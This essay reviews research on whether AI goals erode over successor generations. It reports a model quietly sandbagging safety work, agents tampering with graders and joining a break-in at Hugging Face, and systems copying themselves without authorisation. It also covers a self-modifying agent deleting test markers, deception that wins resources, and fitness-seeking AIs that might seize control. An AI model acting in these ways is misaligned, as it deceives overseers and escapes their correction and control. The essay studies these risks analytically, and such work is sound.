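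The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The values behind the behaviour may therefore not have been bad. The concealment is more worrying when AI systems build their own successors, because a system that quietly does poor work on safety research would be unreliable at checking its successor.

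Neither company's results show what AI systems would pass on if they built successors by themselves. Human developers designed the tests, decided which behaviour counted as a fault, corrected the training and chose what to release. This is the outside correction that Tětek and colleagues left out of their model. The Claude figures are good evidence that developers can sharply reduce a fault once they have measured it, but poor evidence that AI systems would do the same without supervision, since a system with the fault might not regard it as one. The OpenAI result shows that unwanted changes can appear between generations even with people in charge.

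### How far alignment training carries over

Goals would be much easier to pass on if a successor could learn them in a few situations and apply them in all the others. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that this sometimes works. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test that used fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the choice. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

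Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. An AI that trained its successor to pass a fixed set of checks could make the same mistake, and those checks would not reveal it.

Jack Lindsey was less optimistic about present methods in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because some methods may generalize well while most do not. But if the effects are usually narrow, a builder would have to teach and check the same value separately in many contexts. New abilities would keep adding contexts, so the work might never be finished, as the defender of the careless-builder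 argument suspected.

### Whether AI systems can do the correcting

If people stopped correcting each generation, AI systems would have to do it. There is good evidence that they can repair faults someone has already defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

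Deciding which work is worth doing seems to be harder for AI systems. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, chance alone typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so 60% is not far above guessing. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found no improvement, with two models scoring near chance and one below it.

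A model might be bad at choosing between proposals but good at recognizing that a successor's goals have changed. But both tasks require judgment where no measurement gives the answer. If a line of AI systems could repair only measurable faults, the parts of the original goals that someone had turned into tests would be the most likely to survive, and the rest could fade without anyone noticing.

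Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its evaluation criteria along with everything else, a higher score may mean only that the test now measures something different. They also found that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement procedures have focused more on gains in ability than on whether constraints survive and whether people can still intervene. They note that there is still limited evidence that a fault can be repaired and stay repaired in later successors.

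## What mathematical models of selection among AIs predict

Value erosion begins with a changed goal in one successor, but competition can remove the original goals from a whole population only if selection pushes in the same direction for many generations. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that such sustained selection is less common than people assume. In response to the claim that limited resources and competitors who pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure, he asked how much pressure they produce.

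### When selection adds up

Yudkowsky says selection can build complex features only when several conditions hold. Things must replicate, and they must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. The correlation between characteristics and reproduction must last. Distant descendants must still closely resemble their ancestors, and newcomers must often replace a large part of the population. All of this must continue through many rounds.

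Companies meet only some of these conditions. They compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but a spin-off has different managers and may have a different character. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't accumulate for more than about four generations. DNA copying, by contrast, introduces only about one error per hundred million letters per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage therefore has time to spread over 768 generations, and another gene that depends on it can then arise. Yudkowsky concludes that the complicated features of companies come mostly from the people who design them and that bankruptcy explains only a little.

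Self-copying nanomachines could fail to evolve for the opposite reason. If their makers encrypted the building instructions so that any error scrambled the whole text, all working copies would have the same instructions, and selection would have almost no differences to act on. The machines would also run out of raw material after a few generations, and then few new ones could appear unless old ones kept dying.

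A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that selection can matter a lot without building anything complex. If a single nanomachine lost the circuit that stops it from replicating, its descendants could multiply without limit. Hanson's frontier colonists also don't need to evolve new abilities, because a rare type present from the start only has to outrun the others. The objection is correct, and it applies to value erosion, which only requires one set of goals to become more common than another.

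The number of generations this takes depends on the difference in growth. Suppose a lineage with new goals starts as one millionth of the population. With a 3% advantage in growth per generation, it needs about 467 generations to become half the population. It needs 20 if it grows twice as fast as the rest, and 6 if ten times as fast.

AI lineages can meet most of Yudkowsky's conditions. Developers can copy software exactly and replace an old model with a new one for all users at once. But a redesigned successor may resemble its builder no more than a spin-off resembles its parent company. The number of rounds of selection is also unknown. If the critic who expected only a handful of handovers is right, selection will matter only where differences in growth are very large.

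Deliberate design can let a population adapt even when it has few generations in which to do so. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models individuals that choose between two actions, only one of which produces offspring in each generation. A lineage grows fastest if its members choose each action as often as that action succeeds. When the odds change, only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population has recovered 99% of the growth it was losing through unsuitable behaviour.

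| How the population adapts | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| Individuals also learn, and pass on what they learn | 22 |
| They also try one new variant per generation | 6.2 |
| They try ten variants and keep the best | 3.9 |

These figures assume that learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and that a variant can close up to half of it. With less effective learning, the advantage over natural selection would be smaller.

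Lo and Zhao prove that if the evaluation rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants brings the lineage to that behaviour sooner, so search helps only when the evaluation is right. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code. One of its descendants earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on.

Natural selection can eventually correct such a mistake in their model, because it acts on actual growth and a few individuals had the best behaviour from the start. The correction can be very slow. If the best lineage chooses one action 60% of the time and the faulty evaluation leads the others to settle at 55%, the best lineage grows only about 0.5% faster. Starting at one in 10,000, it would take roughly 1,800 generations to become half the population. "Best" here means only fastest-growing, so selection would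 not correct a mistake about what people want unless the behaviour they wanted also led to faster growth.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris studies where a population of self-designing programs ends up in the long run. He places all possible programs on an infinite tree, where each program branches to the successors it might design and no lineage returns to an earlier design. The chance that program m designs program n is Qₙₘ, and the fitness of program m, written fₘ, is the amount of computing resources people give its descendants. People control f by deciding which programs to run, but they don't control Q, because the successor a program proposes depends on its code.

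If yₘ is the amount of program m now running, the amount of program n in the next generation is

new yₙ = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ

where the sum covers every program m.

A program's own fitness can be a poor predictor of how large its lineage will become. In an invented example, program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. Program B has a fitness of only 1.2, but its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage is larger for the first four generations, but B's is larger from the fifth and makes up 99% of the two combined after twenty.

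Harris therefore measures success by the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from 1, the exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

This is the lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation, which is 1.5 for A and 2 for B. Wang and colleagues met the same problem in practice when they found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor measure of its potential for further improvement. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the system they built in response, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges each agent by the combined results of its descendants.

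Harris bases his criterion for takeover on the exponent. Under this criterion, any lasting advantage in long-run growth eventually leads to takeover, but this can take a long time. If two lineages start at equal size and grow 2-fold and 1.98-fold per generation, the slower one is still 61% as large as the other after fifty generations and takes 458 generations to fall to 1%.

Lineages with the same exponent need not both survive. In one of Harris's examples, a lineage falls behind another by a half in the first generation, then by a third, a quarter and so on. The handicap shrinks towards zero, so the long-run growth rates are equal, but after a hundred generations the lineage is only about 1% as large as its rival, and its share keeps falling towards zero. If the handicaps were instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the lineage would always stay at least half as large as its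 rival. So even if checking successors becomes easy, a careful lineage survives only if its handicap shrinks fast enough for the total loss to stay limited.

### Why fitness need not rise

If every program copied itself perfectly, average fitness could never fall. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved a result of this kind in 1930, and in Harris's notation it reads

change in mean f = Var(f) / mean f

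The variance, Var(f), measures how much fitness differs between programs and is never negative. Programs that redesign themselves violate the assumption of perfect copying. Harris's simplest counterexample is a chain in which each program designs exactly one successor, less fit than itself. Fitness can fall to zero because selection has no competing program to favour.

Harris admits that it seems strange for a capable designer to build worse successors, but points out that a temporary loss of fitness might be necessary for later success. A designer could also build a worse successor by mistake, as when models in the retraining experiments lost good behaviour that nobody was measuring.

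A mild safeguard gives only a weak guarantee of growth. Harris proves that if each program has at least a fixed chance, η, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, long-run growth is at least η times the highest fitness the population can reach. If η is 10% and the highest fitness is 2, the guaranteed growth factor is only 0.2, at which the population would shrink by 80% every generation.

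The result is much stronger if programs can produce locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original and only produce more copies of themselves. If every program has a chance of at least η of producing a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value. Programs with noticeably lower fitness shrink to a negligible share of the population.

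The proof compares growth inside and outside the locked lines. Suppose the highest fitness is 2 and η is 1%. A locked line with that fitness doubles every generation. Unlocked programs multiply no faster, and at least 1% of their offspring become locked copies, so the unlocked population grows at most 1.98-fold per generation. Even if every new design had the highest fitness, only half the population would still be unlocked after 69 generations, and only 1% after 458. The fittest locked lines also outgrow the less fit ones.

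### Perfect copies in an imperfect competition

Under this theorem, if a program with the original goals produces a locked copy, that copy's line keeps those goals for as long as it lasts. But exact copying also lets selection between lineages run to completion, so the line's share of the population falls to zero if its fitness is even slightly below the maximum.

The theorem determines the final fitness but not the final goals. Programs with very different goals may be equally fit, and Harris shows that the mix of surviving lineages may keep changing indefinitely, even after fitness has stabilized. Lineages with almost any goal could survive if strategy stealing worked perfectly. But if valuing growth for its own sake gave even a small lasting advantage, only lineages with that value would survive.

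The theorem depends on the upper limit on fitness. Without it, a new program can be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its offspring outnumber all the locked copies made before it. Most of those offspring may be useless, and this can happen again with the next breakthrough. With a small η, programs of zero fitness could repeatedly make up nearly the whole population, although average fitness would reach ever higher peaks. The theorem is therefore more relevant when technology has levelled off than when improvements are large and frequent.

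Harris also considers how useful the surviving programs would be to people. If the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness stays within fixed limits and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's expected usefulness converges to the average at maximum fitness. People could then predict how useful the population would become if they knew what the fittest programs were like. The result does not cover cases in which a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, since such a program might still appear when nearly all the others are good.

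### When deception brings resources

Suppose people allocate computing resources partly by judging how useful each AI seems. An AI can then gain resources by being capable or by deceiving its judges. Harris writes this as

f = capability + deception

where each term is the amount of fitness that the trait contributes. With locked copies and limited fitness, he proves that both terms converge to their highest reachable values. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 1, the population approaches a fitness of 11. An honest program with the greatest possible capability has a fitness of only 10. If its locked line and a deceptive one with a fitness of 11 started equal, the honest line would be less than 1% as large after fifty generations.

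This result depends on two assumptions. Harris treats capability and deception as independent, so becoming more deceptive never makes an AI less capable, and he assumes that deception increases an AI's resources on average. If inspectors caught deceivers often enough for deception to reduce their resources on average, selection in the same model would favour honesty. The model shows what happens when people reward deception by mistake, but it can't be used to estimate how often they will.

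Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. An AI would then gain nothing by misleading a human judge, though it might still exploit flaws in the test, as the program that deleted the markers did. But nobody has an objective test for kindness, and selecting only on computing tasks would do nothing in particular to make AIs kind or keep them kind.

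### Helping people as insurance

In Harris's model, people can allocate resources by any rule they like. Lo and Zhao ask what selection favours when people mainly influence which systems recover after a failure. In their model, helping people works like insurance against failures that disable a whole lineage at once.

A lineage can have some of its systems help people while the rest use all their resources to replicate. If people offer no other reward, the fastest-growing lineage has this fraction of helpful systems:

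p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The chance of a shared failure in each generation is p, and a helpful system gives up a fraction c of its resources. People restore a helpful system with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, where s measures their accuracy and must be above one half. The lineage's own ability to recover is a, and the recovery that people can provide is h.

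The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common and helping is cheap. The second subtracts the protection that unhelpful systems get when people restore them by mistake. The third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% sacrifice, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of human restoration | Helpful systems if the lineage can't restore itself | If its own capacity is 10% of people's |
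|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, selection favours helpfulness only if people's accuracy is above about 86%, even when the AI systems depend on people completely. If people never make a mistake, helpfulness still disappears once the lineage can provide about 20% as much recovery as people can. Helpfulness can survive with less accurate people and a more self-sufficient lineage if failures are more common or helping takes fewer resources.

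A lineage can become independent of people in two ways. First, it can put resources into repairing itself. Lo and Zhao find that selection then switches abruptly, because the fastest-growing lineage stops helping people altogether as soon as a unit of resources yields more recovery through self-repair than through helping. Second, the AI population can grow until people's capacity for restoration is spread too thinly to matter. If the systems have some ability to recover and can keep growing without people, helpfulness eventually disappears for good, even if nobody improves self-repair technology.

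People may also stop working out which AI systems deserve restoration. The work takes effort, while the benefits of helpful AI may reach everyone. People who make no effort then do better than those who do, and judgments about restoration become less accurate. Lo and Zhao model this as selection among human types over generations, which is too slow to describe policy realistically. But governments and companies are also tempted to leave the inspecting to others, and they can give in much faster.

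Regular rewards are more reliable than insurance. If people reward systems in normal times as well as after failures, selection favours complete helpfulness whenever

(2s − 1) × reward ≥ c

With 90% accuracy and a 10% sacrifice, a reward equal to 12.5% of a system's normal growth would be enough, however rare failures were.

Punishment is harder to get right. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, people restrict the replication of systems they judge unhelpful, but 10% of their judgments are wrong. Helping slows a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15% and escaping from human control by 20%. Honest helpers grow fastest only if the penalty cuts a system's growth by between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is weaker, systems that ignore people grow fastest. Above that range, mistaken penalties slow honest helpers so much that fakers outgrow them.

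Selection might also favour some helpfulness, but too little for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. The researchers sampled 400,000 combinations of assumptions, all with AI systems that couldn't restore themselves, and selection favoured enough helpfulness in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% in normal times raised this to 36%. The researchers warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, because nobody knows how often shared failures will occur or how accurate people will be.

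### How long the adjustment takes

These results describe the behaviour that selection eventually favours. Lo and Zhao also simulated how long a population takes to get there, and found a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations, depending on the settings. In all three cases they simulated, people had first used penalties and rewards to make most systems helpful, then gave up both. They continued to favour helpful systems after failures, and the systems still could not restore themselves. Helpfulness drifted down towards long-run levels of 20%, 38% and 48%, but it averaged at least 87% over the first fifty generations, so an observer could easily have thought it was secure.

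Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which they estimate takes three months to a year. At two generations a year, the adjustment would last 300 to 1,100 years. If AI systems built a successor every day, it would last about two to six years.

The decline is much faster if people restore systems regardless of how they behaved, because helping then brings no advantage. If helping uses 5% of a lineage's resources, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a selfish one falls to about 8% of its starting value in fifty generations. The slow decline in the simulations therefore depends on people continuing to reward helpfulness after they have given up direct control.

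These results also depend on the systems not deliberately searching for better behaviour. Each simulated lineage behaved the same way throughout, and only its share of the population changed. In Lo and Zhao's other model, learning and search reduced the time to adapt from 145 generations to about 6. AI systems that looked for ways to grow faster could presumably discover that helping no longer benefited them, long before selection replaced them.

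### What a test selects for

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes simulations in which people see only test results. Each model is a bundle of beliefs, and each belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with higher average scores contribute more to the next generation, while true value has no direct effect on reproduction. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, with or without any intention to deceive.

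The quality of the test is the correlation, ρ, between score and true value. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs, which are harmful but score well, was 25% for a worthless test, 17% for a test with a correlation of 0.5 and 10% for one with a correlation of 0.8. Selection by the worthless test raised the share from 25% to about 35%, because it removed low-scoring beliefs whether or not they were harmful. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained.

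Selection strength made much less difference. When Eicher raised it fifteenfold, the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21%. Stronger selection mainly made the population reach its final state sooner. A developer with a poor test would therefore get better results by improving it than by relying on it more heavily, which would mainly produce the same bad results faster.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs scored equally well on average, and neutral ones scored lower. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population. When 50% did, they made up 55%.

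The rise from 10% to 32% probably overstates the effect of selection. The 10% includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes every belief that scores well and does harm. Neutral beliefs had an average value close to zero, so some of them must have belonged in this broader category from the start. If benign and neutral beliefs were equally common at first and selection removed every neutral one, the deceptive cluster would grow from 10% to only 18%. Even so, a test that can't separate benign from deceptive beliefs makes both more common.

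When Eicher replaced some of the models' beliefs with random new ones, selection had more variation to act on, and the average test score under the strongest selection rose from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not improve and was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

Eicher tried several remedies. On its own, rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value. Steadily improving the correlation between score and value reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which could put off companies that sell models on their scores. Combining both measures with random changes in beliefs reduced the deceptive share by about 9 percentage points and raised true value, while scores stayed about the same. Eicher compared each remedy only with doing nothing, so it is unclear whether the combination needed all three parts.

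### Who sets fitness

The models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about what allows a lineage to grow.

| Model | What sets fitness | Does harming people slow a lineage's growth? | Where new designs come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Computing resources that people allocate | Only if people notice and respond | Each program designs its successors |
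| Lo and Zhao, on humans and AI | Replication, shared failures and human restoration | Yes, while the lineage needs people | None appear, and only the shares of existing types change |
| Eicher | Scores on an evaluator's test | Only as far as the test detects it | Random changes in beliefs, in some simulations |

In Hanson's model of colonization, physics and the distance between oases determine which colonists stay in front, and no one can choose to reward anything but speed. Harris and Eicher instead assume that people choose what to reward, so competition could preserve human values if those people chose well and could measure what they wanted. Lo and Zhao's model lies between these cases, because human influence lasts only as long as AI systems need it. Each model therefore shows which values gain or lose under a given rule for growth, but none can show that competition erodes values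 in general.

These models also leave out much of what capable AI systems might do. Harris's programs don't communicate, form alliances or adjust the design of their successors to what competitors are doing. Lo and Zhao's systems and Eicher's don't plan for their own survival. The models therefore can't be used to test whether strategy stealing would work.

If control over fitness passes from people to the AI systems, the outcome depends on how much variety is left. Lo and Zhao prove that when selection no longer favours helpfulness, the population moves towards the least helpful type that still exists. Selection can't produce a missing type, so if people had used their control to fill the world with exact copies of one helpful system, the copies would stay helpful, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's encrypted nanomachines would hardly evolve. But people would have to eliminate every alternative.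 A selfish lineage that survived as one millionth of the population and grew twice as fast as the rest would make up half of it within twenty generations.

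## Who selects AI systems now, and for what

At the end of 2026, people still decide which AI systems to train, release and copy, so they largely control what makes a lineage grow. But they make these decisions while competing with one another. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this competition will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense, even if nobody wants such systems.

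### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems differ because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. They resemble their predecessors because developers reuse designs, data and training environments, even when they train a new model from scratch. Some spread faster because customers prefer them and competitors imitate them.

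Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents may act alike most of the time, but the second does better whenever an undetected offence is profitable. An agent that a firm can't easily remove from its daily operations is also more likely to stay in use than one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

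He doubts that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature would protect people. Animals help others that may return the favour or that share their genes, but very capable AIs would gain little from human favours and would be more closely related to one another than to humans. Lo and Zhao's insurance model is a partial exception, because people have something to offer as long as AI systems need them after a failure.

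Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The programs that replaced such systems learned for themselves and performed better, but people understood them less. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither intended nor predicted. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence of selfishness in AI systems, since a system that nobody understands may still do what its users want.

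The three conditions are also easy to meet. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Google Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because it served its users better, so selection in a market can reward usefulness.

### Breeders and feral systems

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs under human breeding meet them too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result. Selfishness is common in the wild because no one there chooses which animals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines selection to cover both breeding and selection in the wild, then draws a conclusion that holds only for selection in the wild.

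Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, which is the usual test in biology. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since developers decided which ones to build and release. Developers also make large, deliberate changes to their systems, and they borrow ideas from competitors, so AI lineages are more tangled than family trees in nature.

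Competition between companies doesn't have to make their products dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and a disaster can ruin an airline. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from aviation because it has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and because its own designers don't understand how it works. A third difference is that value erosion can be harder to notice than a plane crash, because an AI that has lost some of its original goals may go on pleasing its customers.

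Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich also stress. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Domestication can also change a lineage's original goals, as it did when breeders turned wolves into dogs by selecting for what they wanted. Companies could likewise keep full control of their AI systems and still select away values that customers won't pay for. Human control makes it less likely that AI systems will come to value expansion above all else, but it protects other values only if the people in control reward those values.

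For selection to become wild again, AI systems would have to "go feral", which means copying themselves without human supervision, with variation among the copies, and competing for resources such as computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone will set up such a contest deliberately, or that systems will escape through human error or in some way nobody has foreseen. They agree with Hendrycks that the result would be very dangerous.

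A system might also hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide it. They argue that natural selection could produce that selfishness only if it increased little by little over many generations and developers never selected against it, and they see no good reason to expect this. However, the experiments in which safe models gradually became compliant through retraining suggest that a harmful trait can build up in small steps if nobody compares each model with the original.

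Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI systems free of human control would direct their own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. This argument is less convincing because each lineage could plan its successors with great foresight without controlling which lineages grew fastest. Similarly, Hanson's colonists may all choose their launch dates carefully, but the slower ones still fall behind.

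### How close uncontrolled evolution is

*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes almost the same distinction. It describes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral, and classes today's methods of AI development as domestication.

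The two sides disagree about how close the second scenario is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say these abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible, even though evolution did not produce them. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that today's systems want only what people have programmed into them. But he supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the two sides differ less about policy than about how urgent the threat is.

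Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously on one task in 10,000, a thousand random tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Over a million tasks, the system would fail disastrously about a hundred times. Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected for outward traits without understanding genes. But a company may run thousands of copies of a faulty model at once, unlike a breeder with a dangerous dog.

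The researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of this work took place. They argue that any imperfect control selects for systems that can escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*.

An invented example suggests that control can work without being perfect. Suppose each escaped system makes 20 copies, and people find and delete 99% of them. On average 0.2 copies remain, so the population dies out. But if a variant avoids deletion 10% of the time, it leaves two copies on average and spreads. People therefore have to delete enough copies that even the hardest variant to catch leaves fewer than one survivor on average.

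Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. One possible measure is the average number of surviving copies, though regulators would need to know how many copies they had missed.

### Models trained to win an audience

Breeders who fully control reproduction can still produce harmful traits if they select for success with an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news events. For each item, a model wrote two messages. Simulated customers, voters or readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with 20 different personalities, chose the one they preferred. One method trained the model to imitate the winning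 message and the reasoning behind it. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on new items. With the second method, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of the contests, where 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of misconduct, with these results:

| Task and misconduct | Qwen before training | Qwen after | Llama before training | Llama after |
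|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Misconduct increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article reported at least 78.

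The increases look larger as percentages of the original rates. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, but from a low starting point, and more than 95% of its posts still contained no disinformation. El and Zou's summary also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The version of Qwen with that rise gained only 2.4 percentage points in vote share.

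Success and dishonesty did not always increase together. With the first training method, Qwen's sales results improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet misrepresentation rose by 57%. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. The experiment therefore shows that training for popularity can make a model less honest when nothing in the training rewards honesty, but it doesn't show that a model must deceive people to win them over.

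El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. A company that watched only its sales would see an improvement and might use the new model to train the next one. El and Zou trained each model only once, so they didn't test whether the dishonesty would keep growing over many generations.

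This loss of honesty falls under the copying term of the Price equation. It doesn't require honest models to be driven from the market first, because customers' choices determine what each model learns.

### Systems that seek whatever gets them selected

Training could also lead a model to care about being selected. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "fitness-seeking" for motives centred on doing well in training and tests. A fitness-seeking model might want a high reward for its current task, training that reinforces each of its actions, or deployment by its developers. These motives are plausible because they are simple and would produce high scores on almost any task.

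Current models already show some of the expected behaviour. They write programs that contain the answers to particular tests, train on the test questions and play down problems in their work. Lo and Zhao describe a larger case from a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such behaviour is consistent with fitness-seeking, but it doesn't prove that the agents valued high scores for their own sake.

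Boudry objects to describing language models as deceptive in the way animals are. A moth with misleading wing markings leaves more offspring if it fools a bird, but a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools its user. This is a reasonable objection to treating models as organisms that struggle to survive, but it doesn't rule out fitness-seeking. A system can pursue a high score without any interest in its own survival, much as a chess program pursues checkmate.

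Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers safer in several ways than a system that secretly plans to take over the world. Developers can often satisfy them with few resources, for example by simply giving them the reward. Two copies working on different tasks have no shared goal, so one may report the other to earn a reward. Fitness-seekers also tend to misbehave early enough for people to notice, because a system that cares only about its current task gains nothing by waiting.

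Fitness-seekers might do good work only where someone could check it. Research on making AI more capable is easier to check than safety research, because developers can run an experiment and see whether the scores rise. Fitness-seekers could therefore speed up the building of successors while producing safety work that merely looks sound. Their motives might also change during use, and a copy that adopted an ambitious long-term goal might pass it to others through shared memory. Redwood Research expects that sufficiently powerful fitness-seekers would eventually take control by force if that became the most reliable way to get what they wanted.

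The most worrying case for value erosion is a fitness-seeker that builds its own successor. If it wanted only a high score on the current task, it would have no reason to care what the successor valued, beyond what its graders tested. It would behave like the careless builder of the earlier argument, even if it didn't want powerful descendants. A system that wanted its own ways of thinking to remain in use would have more reason to make a faithful copy, but it would be copying the desire to be selected.

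### What developers give up to compete

Developers could resist these pressures by refusing to release unsafe systems or by slowing down. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The statement's organizers cite this decision and say that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

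The decision is what we would expect from Hendrycks's argument. A developer that pauses alone is like the lineage in the treaty game that checks its successors while its rival hurries. But a single decision can't show how much competition contributed, and a company may drop a promise and still value what the promise protected. Its staff might still want to pause if their rivals paused too.

The Chinese developer Moonshot, by contrast, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

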